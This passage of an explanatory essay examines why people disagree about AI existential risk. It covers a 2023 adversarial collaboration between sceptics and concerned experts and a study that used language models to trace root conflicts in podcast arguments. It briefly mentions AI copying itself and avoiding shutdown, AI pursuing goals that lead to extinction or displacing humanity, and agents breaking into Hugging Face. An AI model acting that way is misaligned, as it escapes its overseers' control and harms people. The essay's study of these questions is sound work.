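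titotal considers the objection that debate would correct the worst estimates. He doubts it would help enough. If a threat is overestimated by a factor of 50,000 and discussion cuts this by a factor of 100, the estimate is still 500 times too high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested how much discussion changes people's minds about AI.

### Eight weeks of discussion

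An *adversarial collaboration* is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the project found through Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and through the effective altruism community.

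Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, discussed it online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

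Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they changed their views so little. The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed on some important points. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

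Four disagreements remained:

- how long it would take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The groups differed most clearly on when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

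The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to judge arguments. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after people arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The dispute over general premises and demonstrated mechanisms is therefore a real difference, which remained after the two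 groups had studied each other's arguments and discussed them for weeks.

We can't tell from this who was right. There were 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so we also can't tell how common each way of reasoning is, or whether it comes from being a superforecaster, an AI expert or something else. The forecasts are from 2023, so neither group had seen the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

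Adversarial collaborations don't usually end with one side giving in. When researchers asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). Those scholars could at least run experiments on the question they disagreed about, which isn't possible when the question is about an existential catastrophe in 2100.

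### Sorting public arguments into premises

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in people's public statements. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its current version covers 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Truong and colleagues used AI language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and decided on the final version.

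The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person and looked for conflicting premises in the resulting 9,182 pairs. A conflict counted as a *root* if settling another conflict wouldn't resolve it.

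If people disagreed about every type of premise equally, each type's share of the root conflicts would match its share of all the premises. It didn't:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts make up about two thirds of the root conflicts. Truong and colleagues describe the main division as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and faults that nobody foresaw.

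The guests on one podcast aren't a random sample, and people may argue differently in an interview from how they reason in private. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the models summarised the guests accurately, but weaker evidence that they correctly identified the root conflicts, which is a harder judgement. The study also doesn't assess whether the premises are true.

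One pair is Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are overstated and manageable. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which were roots. The roots were whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the way people have countered past dangers is any guide to one that allows no second chance. The other four conflicts all depended on how gradually AI improves, so settling that forecast would resolve five of the seven.
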